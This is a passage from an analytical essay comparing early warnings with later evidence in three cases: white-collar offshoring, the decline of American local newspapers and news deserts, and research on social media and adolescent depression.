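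*Offshore miscalculations*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, reported that the number of computer programmers, who had Blinder's maximum score of 100, fell by 68,000, or nearly 15%, between 2002 and 2005. Over the same years, four other computer occupations on his list gained 210,570 jobs. Three years of early data from one industry could not settle the matter, but they suggested that an occupation with a high score could still grow rapidly.

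### The test, ten years later

In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Ozimek (2019) matched Blinder's scores to census survey data on 414 occupations and found no relationship between an occupation's score in 2007 and its job growth over the following decade. The result held with or without giving larger occupations more weight, and with or without the jobs Blinder had considered immovable.

Ben Casselman of the New York Times reported the totals in an article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019). Of the 26 highly offshorable occupations with data, 15 gained jobs and 11 lost them, for a combined loss of fewer than 200,000 jobs. Occupations in the second band gained more than 1.5 million jobs. The number of data-entry workers fell, as Blinder feared, but the number of actuaries, also in his top band, kept growing.

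Blinder's scores did predict where working from home would grow. The share of Americans working at home rose from 3.3% in 2000 to 5.2% in 2017, and over the last ten of those years it rose most in the occupations he had rated easiest to offshore. This is good evidence that he had measured a real property of jobs.

Ozimek was chief economist of Upwork, an online marketplace for remote freelancers that benefits from good news about remote work. His main finding uses public data and published scores, so others can check it. The test itself has two more serious limits. His data end in 2017, before the pandemic. The test also shows only that exposed occupations did not shrink relative to others, and some of their work could still have moved abroad if demand rose fast enough to make up for the loss.

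Other research found some harm. Liu and Trefler (2019), in *A Sorted Tale of Globalization*, studied American white-collar workers exposed to service imports from China and India. Moves into unemployment rose by 0.9 percentage points, and the earnings of workers who stayed in their occupation fell by 2.3%. Oldenski (2019), in *Do multinational firms export jobs?*, reports that most US firms that expand offshoring hire more people at home at the same time, though less-educated workers and those doing routine tasks tend to lose. Blinder's warning of mass job loss was a false alarm, but a count of jobs would not show these smaller harms.

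### Possible is not the same as worthwhile

Blinder gave his own explanation to the New York Times in 2019, in remarks that the magazine Governing reprinted. He had assumed that the huge wage gap would push the work to India "rather than to South Dakota", and he conceded that he and others had overlooked some of the costs of moving it. His second 2007 paper had already described the domestic alternative, using Citibank's move of back-office work to South Dakota as an example of outsourcing that was not offshoring.

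A job can score 90 and still stay in the country. Suppose a firm considers moving a claims analyst's job from New York to another country. Working at a distance brings extra costs, such as supervision across time zones, misunderstandings and staff turnover.

| Location | Salary | Extra cost of distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York office | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| South Dakota, from home | $55,000 | $5,000 | $60,000 |
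| Bangalore | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Bangalore, with better tools | $20,000 | $35,000 | $55,000 |

The firm would save money by moving the job to India, and more by moving it to South Dakota. Blinder's score would be the same in every row because it depends only on the nature of the work, not on salaries or the cost of distance. The exposure scores for Chinese imports had also included the actual growth in imports, but Blinder had no equivalent figure because there was hardly any data on service offshoring.

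Online hiring gives a rough idea of how large the gap can be. *Offshoring, Reshoring, and the Evolving Geography of Jobs* (Broecke, 2024), a review for the OECD, cites a study of contracts on a large online job platform. All the work was remote, yet clients hired abroad for less than a third of grant-writing jobs and 24% of corporate law jobs.

### Correcting the count with gravity

Baldwin and Dingel, in *Telemigration and Development*, propose a way to get from jobs that could move to jobs that probably will. They use the gravity equation, which economists have long used to predict trade between countries. In simplified form:

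trade from country A to country B ∝ (A's supply × B's demand) ÷ distance^0.707

Supply means the earnings of workers in A who can do the work remotely, and demand means B's spending on such work. Baldwin and Dingel estimated the exponent from trade in business services among the G20 countries between 2005 and 2019. Their estimate implies that doubling the distance between two countries cuts this trade by about 39%. Sharing a language raises the trade by almost half. Distance matters even for work delivered electronically, perhaps because clients and suppliers still need to meet and understand each other.

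They then supposed that technology cut the distance between the United States and India by a quarter. Trade would rise by about 18% on their approximation, or 23% if one applies the exponent exactly. In 2019 Americans bought $11.13 billion of business services from India. That would pay 2.38 million Indian workers at $2.34 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, so an 18% rise would pay about 420,000 more. The same extra $2 billion would pay only about 24,000 Americans at the average wage in computer and mathematical jobs. Both figures are far below 30 to 40 million.

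The calculation is crude, and it probably understates the trade because its category of business services leaves out software and telecommunications, which trade statistics record separately. The omission of software matters because programmers were at the top of Blinder's list. But a rough version of the calculation was feasible in Blinder's day. Other economists published gravity estimates for services in 2009, using data that ended in 2006.

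A deeper problem is that this form of the equation rules out sudden change, because a given percentage fall in costs always has the same proportional effect. Baldwin and Dingel therefore built another model without that assumption. In it, rich countries have a large productivity lead in a few sophisticated services and a smaller lead, of about the same size, in each of the rest. High costs of distance keep nearly all of these ordinary services at home. Because the lead is so similar across them, they become worth moving at nearly the same time as those costs fall. The analyst's job reaches that point in the last row of the table. Trade would then stay low for years and rise abruptly, and past trade would give little warning. Baldwin and Dingel say it would take substantial research to find out whether services follow this pattern.

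### Was the warning false, or only early?

Service offshoring did grow. China's and India's exports of business services rose by 12% a year between 2005 and 2019, almost a fivefold increase before adjusting for inflation, though from a small base. Broecke describes a general decline in offshoring after 2015, followed by signs of a possible new wave after millions of people learned to work remotely during the pandemic. In one survey, the share of US businesses willing to hire fully remote workers anywhere in the world rose from 5% before the pandemic to 10% in September 2020. In another, 7.3% of senior managers said they were moving more jobs abroad because of remote work.

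These figures measure willingness and plans more than jobs that have already moved. Experts quoted in Broecke's review disagree about what will follow. Nicholas Bloom, a Stanford economist who studies remote work, thinks 10% to 20% of US service support jobs, such as software development and payroll, could go overseas within a decade. David Autor, who helped measure the damage from Chinese imports, expects "a little ripple or a little jolt". Most studies Broecke reviewed found that offshoring had only modest effects on total employment.

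The alarm was false for at least its first ten years, and the evidence up to 2024 gives little reason to revive it in its original form, though a smaller version could still prove correct. The warning is hard to refute because Blinder's "decade or two" runs until 2027 and he expected the transition itself to last for decades. It is also hard to check, and in 2007 he complained that governments collected almost no data on which services were moving abroad. Baldwin and Dingel, writing after the pandemic, could divide American work into more than 800 occupations, but figures for international trade in services came in only about a dozen broad categories.

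## The collapse of local news: visible early, acted on late

In 2000, American newspapers earned about four-fifths of their revenue from advertising, which paid for reporters to cover councils, courts and school boards. Online listings, search engines and social networks then took most of the advertising. Since 2005 the country has lost almost 40% of its newspapers and three-quarters of its newspaper jobs, and 238 counties are now news deserts, with no local source of news. The warnings this time were correct, and publishers could track the damage in their own accounts, as Blinder could not for offshoring. Publishers and governments still responded slowly, partly because the number of newspapers, the easiest measure to track, was among the last to fall.

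### How advertising paid for reporting

The newspaper industry's trade association counted $48.7 billion in advertising revenue in 2000, compared with about $10.5 billion from readers. Classified advertisements, the short notices for jobs, cars and homes, brought in $19.6 billion of the advertising revenue. A local paper could charge high prices for them because most people in town had nowhere else to look. Few advertisers cared about a report on the county budget, but such reports ran alongside the ads and gave people a reason to buy the paper.

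Craigslist, which began in San Francisco in 1995 as an email list, let people post most notices for free. Listings attract readers, who attract more listings, so once enough sellers in a city had switched, the newspaper's classified pages quickly lost their value. Specialist websites took job and car advertisements in the same way. Google and later Facebook let advertisers target particular people, and newspapers lost much of their display advertising, the larger advertisements from shops and car dealers.

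Publishers cut staff and raised subscription prices to make up the shortfall. Some readers left, so the remaining advertisers would pay less, and publishers cut again. Many owners eventually merged their paper with a neighbouring one or closed it. By 2020, according to the Pew Research Center, newspapers were earning more from readers than from advertisers, mainly because advertising revenue had fallen to $8.8 billion.

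### Separating Craigslist from the rest of the internet

The internet changed how people read, shopped and advertised all at once, so comparing newspapers before and after it arrived can't show which change harmed them. Craigslist opened in different cities in different years, which helped economists separate its effect from the others. In a 2014 article in Management Science, Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu compared newspapers that relied heavily on classifieds with those that did not, before and after Craigslist entered their cities. They treated a newspaper as reliant if it employed a classified-advertising manager.

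After Craigslist arrived, classified ad prices at the papers that relied most on classifieds fell by 20.7% relative to the others. Their display ad prices fell by 3.1% and their circulation by 4.4%, while their subscription prices rose by 3.3%. The damage had therefore spread from classifieds to the rest of the business. Seamans and Zhu estimated that Craigslist saved advertisers $5.0 billion between 2000 and 2007. Newspapers took in more than $130 billion from classifieds over those years, so Craigslist was one of several causes.

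Milena Djourelova, Ruben Durante and Gregory Martin used the same staggered openings, from 1995 to 2009, to measure the effect on newsrooms and then on voters. Papers that had relied on classifieds cut more staff after Craigslist entered, and editors covering politics were especially likely to lose their jobs. These papers then published less about politics and lost readers, who did not compensate by getting more news elsewhere. Voters in the affected areas became more likely to support the same party in every race on the ballot, and ideologically extreme candidates did better in congressional elections.

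A possible weakness of both studies is that newspapers with a classified manager tend to be bigger, and bigger newspapers may have been more vulnerable to the internet for other reasons. But to explain the results, those reasons would have to take effect in each city just when Craigslist opened there. The second study appeared in the Review of Economic Studies in 2024, fifteen years after the last opening it covers.

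### Owners, debt and newsprint

Many journalists blame owners more than platforms. *The State of Local News 2025*, the annual survey by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, counts 3,995 newspaper owners in 2005 and just under 1,900 twenty years later (Metzger, 2025). Large chains bought suburban weeklies and merged them. Around Boston, Gannett combined most of its suburban papers into a single website.

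Some of these purchases loaded newspapers with debt just before their income collapsed. McClatchy bought the larger Knight Ridder chain in 2006 for $4.5 billion and took on its debts, then went bankrupt in 2020. A 2007 buyout left the Tribune Company, publisher of the Chicago Tribune and the Los Angeles Times, owing about $13 billion, and the company filed for bankruptcy within a year. Lenders and buyers agreed to these deals because newspapers still looked very profitable.

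*Local Journalism under Private Equity Ownership* (2022), by Michael Ewens, Arpit Gupta and Sabrina Howell, found that newspapers bought by private equity firms published less local news afterwards but were also less likely to close. Financial owners seem to have reduced newspapers' reporting more than the number of newspapers. But Dick Tofel, a consultant and co-founder of the investigative outlet ProPublica, expects big-city papers owned by financial firms to go out of business because of how those firms run them. He gave this view in *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), from the Medill Local News Initiative, which also reports that newsprint prices rose by nearly 18% over the past year and that newspaper revenue is falling by about 5%.

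Small independent papers have little room to absorb either change. Suppose a weekly earns $400,000 a year and spends $390,000, including $40,000 on newsprint. A 5% fall in revenue costs it $20,000 and an 18% rise in the price of newsprint costs it $7,200, so a profit of $10,000 becomes a loss of $17,200. The rise in newsprint prices is more sudden, but the fall in revenue accounts for almost three-quarters of the combined $27,200.

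Independent owners with no private equity backers are closing papers too. The ten largest companies controlled only a tenth of the papers that disappeared in the year before Metzger's report. Nearly every newspaper had to shrink because it lost advertising, and debt and ownership help explain why some shrank much faster than others. No study neatly divides the total decline between lost advertising and these other causes.

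### Warnings and reassurances, 1992 to 2011

People in the industry saw the threat to classifieds before Craigslist existed. In 1992 Robert Kaiser, managing editor of the Washington Post, wrote a memo urging the company to develop electronic classifieds before a competitor did. In 1995 six large newspapers, including the Post, set up CareerPath, a joint website for job advertisements. But any paper that offered cheap listings online would undercut its own most profitable pages.

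The same year, Philip Meyer, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, warned in the American Journalism Review that publishers used to very high profit margins would have to accept much lower ones. He feared that many would cut quality and take the money while they could. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who wrote about the internet, told Newsweek readers in 1995 that no online database would replace their daily newspaper. He was right that a database could not do the reporting, but newspapers got into trouble because they lost advertisers, who did not need a substitute for reporting.

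The industry's own income was the most persuasive reassurance. Newspaper advertising revenue reached a record in 2000 and was only slightly lower in 2005. When McClatchy bought Knight Ridder in 2006, McClatchy's chief executive, Gary Pruitt, argued in the Wall Street Journal that newspapers remained a good business whose total audience, in print and online, was growing. But a growing audience was little help if each online reader brought in far less advertising revenue than a print reader had.

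Meyer's book *The Vanishing Newspaper* (2004) is famous for extending a trend in survey answers about daily newspaper reading until it reached zero in 2043. Meyer knew that trends rarely follow straight lines. His main argument was that newspapers sold influence, which depended on readers' trust, and that owners who cut reporting to protect profits were eroding that influence. He was right about the cuts, but probably too hopeful that good journalism could protect revenue, since people selling used cars switched to free websites however good the local paper was.

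By 2009 newspapers were visibly in crisis, and two essays published that March described what might follow. Clay Shirky, a writer on the internet, argued in *Newspapers and Thinking the Unthinkable* that publishers had foreseen the internet but had planned only for futures in which their business survived. He expected the old system to break before anyone had built a new one, and thought nobody could yet know which experiments would work. Paul Starr, a Princeton sociologist, predicted in the *New Republic* that corruption would increase as fewer reporters watched state and local government. The old system did break before a new one was ready, as Shirky expected, and later research supports Starr's prediction about corruption.

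The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications, published *The Information Needs of Communities* in June 2011. Steven Waldman and his colleagues found that Americans had more media outlets than ever but fewer local reporters, and that scrutiny of local government was most at risk. Their diagnosis was accurate, but their proposals were modest, such as spending more of the government's existing advertising budget on local media and making it easier for news organisations to operate as charities. Michael Copps, an FCC commissioner, complained that the remedies did not match the problem.

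### Which figures fell first

The main measures of the newspaper business fell by very different amounts between 2000 and 2009. These figures come from the industry's own surveys and yearbooks, and the last three rows cover daily papers only.

| Measure | 2000 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified revenue | $19.6 billion | $6.2 billion | −68% |
| Newsroom jobs | 56,400 | 41,500 | −26% |
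| Weekday circulation | 55.8 million | 45.7 million | −18% |
| Number of papers | 1,480 | 1,387 | −6% |

Classified revenue was the clearest early signal, but the total was easy to misread. It fell by 15% in 2001, which looked like the effect of a recession, and by 2005 it had partly recovered to $17.3 billion. Revenue from job advertisements had roughly halved between 2000 and 2002 and never fully returned, but a housing boom was raising revenue from property advertisements. Anyone who separated the categories could have seen by 2005 that newspapers had lost much of their job advertising for good. Property advertising also collapsed when the housing boom ended.

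Newsroom jobs stayed near 55,000 for most of the 2000s and fell steeply only from 2008, so they were a lagging indicator of the financial trouble but still a leading indicator of closures. Circulation had been falling since the 1980s, long before Craigslist, but advertising revenue had grown anyway, so publishers had years of experience suggesting that a slow loss of readers did not matter much.

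Publishers could also have calculated an exposure score like the one for Chinese imports. They knew what share of each paper's revenue came from classifieds, and anyone could see which cities Craigslist had entered. By about 2002, they could have multiplied that share by the expected fall in classified prices to get a rough list of vulnerable newsrooms. Much of the revenue data was private, so a government agency would have needed the publishers' cooperation to do the same.

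The number of papers was the worst measure of the decline, because a newspaper can lose most of its reporters and keep its name. In the Medill data, newspaper employment fell from 365,460 in 2005 to 91,550 in 2024, or from about 41 employees per paper to 17. The Southern Illinoisan still publishes, but it has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. *The State of Local News 2024*, from the Medill Local News Initiative (2024), calls titles with virtually no original local reporting "ghost newspapers", and a count of papers includes all of them.

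Counting titles can also exaggerate the harm. Almost 70% of the papers lost since 2005 were in mainly urban counties, where residents usually had another source of local news.

### What a town loses with its paper

Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy measured what newspaper closures cost local governments in *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020). After a paper closed, the interest rate on new municipal bonds rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points, adding about $650,000 to the cost of an average bond issue. Because papers often close in places that are already getting poorer, where lenders would charge more anyway, the economists compared counties that lost a paper with similar neighbouring counties that kept theirs. Government wages and deficits also rose after closures, and officials more often negotiated bond sales with a bank instead of inviting bids. Lenders apparently charge more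 when nobody monitors how officials spend money.

Newspapers have a small effect on turnout. Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson (2011) studied the opening and closing of daily papers from 1869 to 2004 and found that one additional newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points. A place's first newspaper had the largest effect, about 1 point. After radio and television arrived, the effect weakened in presidential elections but not in congressional ones. Their data end before the worst of the closures and cover national elections. Local elections, where residents have fewer other sources of news, may have suffered more. When the Cincinnati Post closed at the end of 2007, fewer people ran for office in the Kentucky suburbs it had covered most closely, and incumbents became more likely to win.

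Ted Matherly and Brad Greenwood's *No News Is Bad News* (2024) examined how the closures of 65 daily papers between 1996 and 2019 affected corruption. Federal corruption charges rose by 6.9% in the affected districts, and the number of defendants rose by 6.8%. Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of corruption because they also depend on prosecutors' effort. But prosecutors often follow up newspaper stories, so a closure should by itself reduce the number of cases, and the true increase in corruption may be larger.

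These studies all measure closures, so they count a ghost newspaper the same as a fully staffed one. Meghan Rubado and Jay Jennings (2020) instead studied staffing, in California cities covered by 11 newspapers. Where a paper had cut its newsroom staff sharply, fewer candidates ran for mayor, and turnout may have been lower too. Some of the civic damage therefore happens while the newspaper is still publishing.

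### Counting the losses in 2026

Medill's October 2026 figures show 170 newspaper closures between July 2025 and August 2026. They also show that the number of news deserts rose by 26, the largest annual increase in at least five years. Medill describes closures as accelerating, but its earlier counts show little change in the rate.

| Report | Papers lost | Per week | News deserts |
|---|---|---|---|
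| 2024 | 127 in a year | 2.4 | 208, later revised to 206 |
| 2025 | 136 in a year, or 148 with mergers | 2.6 or 2.8 | 212 |
| 2026 | 170 in 14 months | 2.8 | 238 |

Poynter (2025) reported 136 closures for 2025, while Metzger counted 148 papers lost to "closures or mergers", so the other 12 were presumably mergers. Medill describes the 170 papers lost in the 2026 period as closures, but *米国のニュース砂漠、1年で26郡増加で238郡に 新聞170紙が閉鎖・統合* (久遠, 2026), an article for a Japanese trade website, describes them as closures and mergers. If the 170 include mergers, papers disappeared at the same weekly rate in both years. If they are closures alone, the rate rose by about 7%. The two reports also overlap. The Wasatch Wave in Utah closed in July 2025 and appears in the 2025 report, but its closure also falls within the 2026 period.

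Other discrepancies matter less. The web edition of the 2025 report gives 213 deserts and the PDF gives 212, but only 212 fits the later increase of 26. Fortune (2025) wrote that the number of newspapers had fallen from 7,325 in 2005 to 4,490, but those figures exclude dailies. With dailies included, the total fell from 8,891 to 5,419. Medill still counts about 5,400 papers in 2026, despite the 170 closures. New papers and the overlap between reports explain part of this, and Medill has probably also added papers it had missed. Kennedy, in *Medill, after prodding, begins updating and correcting its map of news deserts*, notes that an earlier edition omitted the Baltimore Sun. He trusts the database more for the national picture than for individual counties.

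A change in counting is less likely to explain the increase in news deserts, because Medill added commercial television stations to its survey in 2026, which could only have taken counties off the list. The most likely explanation is where the closures happened. Illinois lost 30 papers, more than any other state, and a 130-mile stretch of five counties in the south of the state now has essentially no local journalism. In 2025, nearly half of all US counties (1,525) had only one source of local news, so a single closure could turn any of them into a desert. The number of deserts can therefore jump even when papers are closing no faster than before, and the count is a poor early warning of the losses that lead up to a jump.

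### Predicting the next news deserts

Medill began publishing a list of counties at risk in 2023. *Forecasting Future News Deserts* (2023) describes the statistical model behind it. Medill's researchers used each county's number of newspapers in 2018, along with its population, income, average age and racial make-up, to predict its number in 2023. They then applied the same relationship to the 2023 figures to predict 2028. The model produces an expected number of papers for each county, written μ, and converts it into the chance of having none:

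chance of no newspaper = e^(−μ)

For counties with one paper in 2023, μ averaged 0.97, which gives a 38% chance of having none by 2028. There were 1,628 such counties, so the model implies that about 620 would lose their only paper within five years. The number of news deserts actually rose by 34 in three years, from 204 in 2023 to 238 in 2026.

The problem probably comes from the conversion formula, which assumes that newspaper counts follow a Poisson distribution. That distribution suits events that happen independently at random, such as calls to a switchboard. For an expected count of 0.97, it gives a 38% chance of no paper, 37% of one and 25% of two or more. Real counties are much more stable, and most that have one paper this year will have one next year. In the model's own test statistics, actual counts varied around the predictions by less than a fifth as much as a Poisson distribution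 implies.

The researchers tested the model on counties they had held back, and it explained 89.7% of the variation in the number of newspapers. But a simpler version that used only the previous number of papers explained 88.5%, so the information about residents added little. The test also used the same years as the original data, so it could not show how well the model would predict future changes.

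The published lists were shorter than the model's totals imply, but the first was still too pessimistic about timing. *The State of Local News 2023* (Medill Local News Initiative, 2023) named 228 counties at substantial risk. Northwestern's student newspaper, The Daily Northwestern (2023), reported that more than 200 counties could become news deserts within five years. Three of those years have passed, and even if every new desert was on the list, only about 15% of the listed counties have become deserts. The 2024 list had 279 counties. In 2025 Medill revised its method and named 249 counties with a greater than 40% chance of becoming deserts within ten years. That implies at least 100 new deserts over the decade, or about 10 a year, which is closer to the recent pace but may be too low.

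A list can identify the most vulnerable counties even if its timing is wrong. National totals can't show whether it did, because they don't identify the counties that lost their last outlet and they subtract any that gained one. The 2025 list covered 16% of the counties with a single source. If it were no better than chance, it would have included about 4 of the 26 new deserts, so finding 15 or 20 on it would show that it was useful.

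Better predictions would probably need information about the papers themselves. The Wasatch Wave closed after its owners retired, and the Aurelia Star in Iowa closed after the county board voted to stop running public notices in it. A press association could easily ask its members each year whether their owners are nearing retirement without a buyer and how much of their income comes from one customer.

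### Can anyone replace a lost paper?

Medill counts about 300 new outlets in the past five years, including 75 in the past year. This is good evidence that the decline of local journalism is still reversible nationally, since people still know how to start and run a newsroom. But many of these outlets do little to replace what closed. Of the 81 start-ups in the 2024 report, 30 were existing newspapers that had stopped printing, according to Poynter (2024).

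New outlets tend to open where people already have local news. Axios' *Most U.S. counties have little to no local news sources* (2024) reported that nearly 90% of new independent sites were in metropolitan areas. None of the 740 sites run by larger networks covered a former news desert.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Green shoots in local news, but not where they’re needed most* (2024) describes a rare case of a community responding quickly. When the last news outlet in Plumas County, California, shut down in 2023, residents launched the Plumas Sun within days. The Sun has no office, volunteers do much of the work, and a local foundation runs the business side. Cairo, Illinois, lost its weekly in 2020 and still has no replacement.

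The persistence of news deserts has two possible explanations, which call for different remedies. Restarting a paper may cost too much, in which case a single large grant could restore one that then supports itself. Or the county may be unable to support a paper now that the advertising has gone, in which case the paper would need a subsidy every year. The second explanation seems at least as important. News deserts have a median household income of $61,595, against $77,719 nationally, and almost 80% of them are rural. The Chesterton Tribune in Indiana closed, reopened and then closed again in 2025, which suggests that keeping a paper open is sometimes harder than restarting it.

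Public money has only recently begun to reach local news outlets. New York and Illinois passed laws to support local news in 2024, thirteen years after the FCC's report. New York had distributed nothing by the time of Metzger's report. In Illinois, 120 outlets received tax credits for retaining journalists, and more than half of those outlets were outside the Chicago area. The state still lost 30 newspapers, but it might have lost more without the credits.

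## Social media and teenagers: disputed evidence and data held by companies

In the early 2010s American teenagers, especially girls, began to report much more depression, in the same years that most of them got smartphones. Psychologists still disagree about how much of the increase social media caused. The evidence supports a modest average harm, probably larger for girls in their early teens, but nobody has shown that social media caused most of the increase. Governments and courts have acted despite this uncertainty. Australia set a minimum age of 16 for social media in December 2025, and in August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay American states at least $12 billion.

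### Two trends and a public warning

Facebook opened to anyone 13 or older in 2006, Apple sold the first iPhone in 2007, and Instagram started in 2010. The Pew Research Center tracked how many teenagers had smartphones, and a yearly federal survey asked 12- to 17-year-olds about symptoms of major depression.

| Year | Teenagers with a smartphone | Major depression in the past year |
|---|---|---|
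| 2011 | 23% | 8.2% |
| 2012 | 37% | 9.1% |
| 2015 | 73% | 12.5% |
| 2018 | 95% | 14.4% |

The depression figure had stayed close to 8% since 2006. Other measures rose as well. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 42% of American adolescents reported persistent sadness or hopelessness in 2021, 50% more than in 2011. Emergency-room visits for self-harm by girls aged 10 to 14 nearly tripled between 2009 and 2015.

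The timing is less clear than the table suggests. Felton (2026) acknowledges in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that the teen suicide rate began to rise around 2008. Few teenagers had smartphones then. Doctors were also changing what they recorded. From 2011, federal guidelines recommended that they screen teenage girls for depression, and in 2015 American hospitals adopted new diagnostic codes that made self-harm easier to record. Felton cites research that found a substantial rise in self-harm visits even after allowing for the new codes, so better recording probably explains only part of the increase.

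The American Academy of Pediatrics warned of "Facebook depression" in 2011, though the evidence was thin. Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, gave the first warning to reach a wide public, in a 2017 article for the Atlantic and a book called *iGen*. By the time she argued that smartphones were making teenagers lonelier and more depressed, nearly all teenagers had one.

### How the same surveys supported opposite claims

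Twenge and three colleagues analysed answers from 506,820 pupils in two long-running American school surveys, Monitoring the Future and the Youth Risk Behavior Survey. Pupils who spent more time on phones and other screens were more likely to have symptoms of depression, or to have considered or attempted suicide.

In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, psychologists at Oxford, analyzed the same two surveys and a British one, the Millennium Cohort Study, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They worried that researchers with this much data could get almost any result by choosing which questions to count as technology use, which to count as well-being, and what else to adjust for. So they ran the analysis under thousands of defensible combinations of those choices and examined the full range of results. Across 355,358 adolescents, digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the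 variation in well-being. Regularly eating potatoes had a negative association with well-being almost as large, and wearing glasses had a larger one.

A share of variation is hard to interpret. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 teenagers use social media heavily.

| | Teenagers | Depressed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 117 | 13% |
| Total | 1,000 | 137 | 13.7% |

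The heavy users are 54% more likely to be depressed. But heavy use explains less than 0.4% of the variation in who is depressed, because most heavy users are not depressed and most depressed teenagers are not heavy users. If heavy use caused the entire difference, ending it would prevent 7 of the 137 cases, or about 5%. Psychologists could truthfully report either a large increase in risk or a tiny association from the same thousand teenagers, and neither number would show whether social media caused any of the depression.

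Twenge, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues replied in 2020 that the 0.4% was too low. Orben and Przybylski had averaged social media together with television, and girls together with boys. They had also adjusted for things that social media might damage, such as how close teenagers feel to their parents. The British survey supports the point about girls. Yvonne Kelly and colleagues reported in 2018 that 14-year-old girls who used social media for five or more hours a day scored 50% higher for depressive symptoms than girls who used it for one to three hours. The difference among boys was 35%.

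Orben and her colleagues also found such differences in a 2022 study of British teenagers. Heavier social media use was associated with lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15. By then, the two sides agreed on more than their public dispute suggested.

### Haidt's case and Odgers's criticism

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argues that between 2010 and 2015 childhood moved from playing in person to looking at phones. He says teenagers lost sleep, attention and time with friends, and that girls suffered most because social media exposed them to constant comparison. His case relies heavily on timing, because depression began rising in several English-speaking and Nordic countries within a few years. He thinks no other explanation fits, since the American economy, for example, was recovering. He also argues that staying off the apps doesn't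 protect a child, because her classmates' social life has moved there. He therefore wants parents and schools to act together, with no social media before 16 and no phones in school.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book in *Nature*. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects Haidt describes and had found small, mixed or no associations. She argued that studies following teenagers over time often suggest that young people who already have problems use social media more, or use it differently. She pointed to other possible causes, including family hardship after the 2008 financial crisis, the opioid epidemic and gun violence. If Haidt is wrong, parents and governments will focus on phones and leave the real causes untreated.

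Odgers is right that timing alone is weak evidence, since much else changed between 2010 and 2015. But the causes she lists do not explain the pattern well either, because opioids and guns are mainly American problems and Haidt's pattern includes countries they hardly affected. The international evidence does not clearly support Haidt, however. In 2023 Matti Vuorre and Przybylski compared Facebook's spread across 72 countries with surveys of well-being and found no general decline, though the surveys covered people aged 15 and over rather than young teenagers in particular.

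### What happens when people quit, and when everyone joins

Experiments can separate cause from coincidence. Hunt Allcott and three other economists recruited 2,743 Facebook users and paid a random group of them to leave the site for four weeks before the 2018 US elections. Leaving raised their reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is the typical distance between one person's score and the average.) Before the 2020 election, Meta and a team of academics ran a similar experiment with about 35,000 people, and they released the results in 2025. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. Women under 25 gained most from leaving Instagram.

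Critics of Haidt cite such results as evidence that the effects are too small to explain a crisis. Felton replies that the trials measure the wrong thing, because they test adults who quit after years of use and Haidt's claim is about children who join. Felton also objects that the trials last only weeks, although children use the apps for years, and that each participant quits while all her friends continue.

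That last difference could matter most. In a simplified form of Felton's argument:

change in symptoms = effect of one's own use + effect of friends' use

Suppose a girl's own use of social media harms her mental health by 0.05 standard deviations, and her schoolmates' use harms it by another 0.15. A trial in which she alone quits would show an improvement of 0.05, while the improvement would be 0.20 if everyone at her school quit. Friends can still affect a girl who has quit by showing her posts, passing on their own anxiety, or arranging their social lives without her. In a 2023 working paper, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found evidence that other people's use can trap users on a platform. American college students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks on their own, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave together. This problem meets Zwetsloot and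 Dafoe's proposed test for a structural risk, because no single teenager can fix it by behaving differently.

Felton, who thanks Haidt and his research partner for comments, does not endorse their theory outright. His argument removes some of the evidence against it but adds none in its favour. The effect of friends' social media use might still be close to zero. Because no individual trial can contradict the theory, it needs support from other evidence.

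The closest thing to a proper test is Facebook's early expansion, when the site opened to American colleges a few at a time between 2004 and 2006. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin took the opening dates for 775 colleges from archived copies of Facebook's home page and matched them to a national survey of student health. In their 2022 article, they report that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The decline was larger among students likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those living off campus.

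Facebook's rollout to colleges is the best evidence that social media can harm a whole group, but it also suggests that the effects of friends' use are not very large. Whole colleges joined at once, so the estimated harm should include those effects, yet it is about the same size as the gain when individuals quit. The studies used different questionnaires, so the similarity may be partly luck. Facebook in 2005 also had no phone app or algorithmic feed, and its users were adults.

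A small rise in average symptoms can still matter because it moves more teenagers past the threshold for major depression. If symptoms follow a bell curve and 8.2% of teenagers are above that threshold, as in 2011, a rise of 0.085 standard deviations increases the share to about 9.6%. The actual share in 2019 was 15.7%, which would take a rise more than four times as large. By this rough calculation, an effect the size of the one at the colleges would explain about a fifth of the increase. Social media on phones may well harm 13-year-olds several times as much as Facebook on desktop computers harmed college students, but no study has measured this difference.

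### Two official reviews of the same evidence

In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, said in a public advisory that nobody could yet conclude social media was safe enough for children. He cited a study in which adolescents who used it for more than three hours a day had twice the risk of poor mental health. In December a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, published a review of the research. The committee concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media had changed adolescent health across the population. It found mostly small effects and weak associations, which might reflect a mixture of good and bad experiences.

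These conclusions are compatible. Murthy asked whether anyone had shown that the platforms were safe, as a regulator would ask about a new medicine, while the committee asked whether anyone had shown that they caused harm. In 2023 researchers could show neither, so each conclusion depended on whether proof of safety or proof of harm was required. Collingridge's dilemma poses the same problem, and neither review could resolve it with better statistics.

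### Following the same children for years

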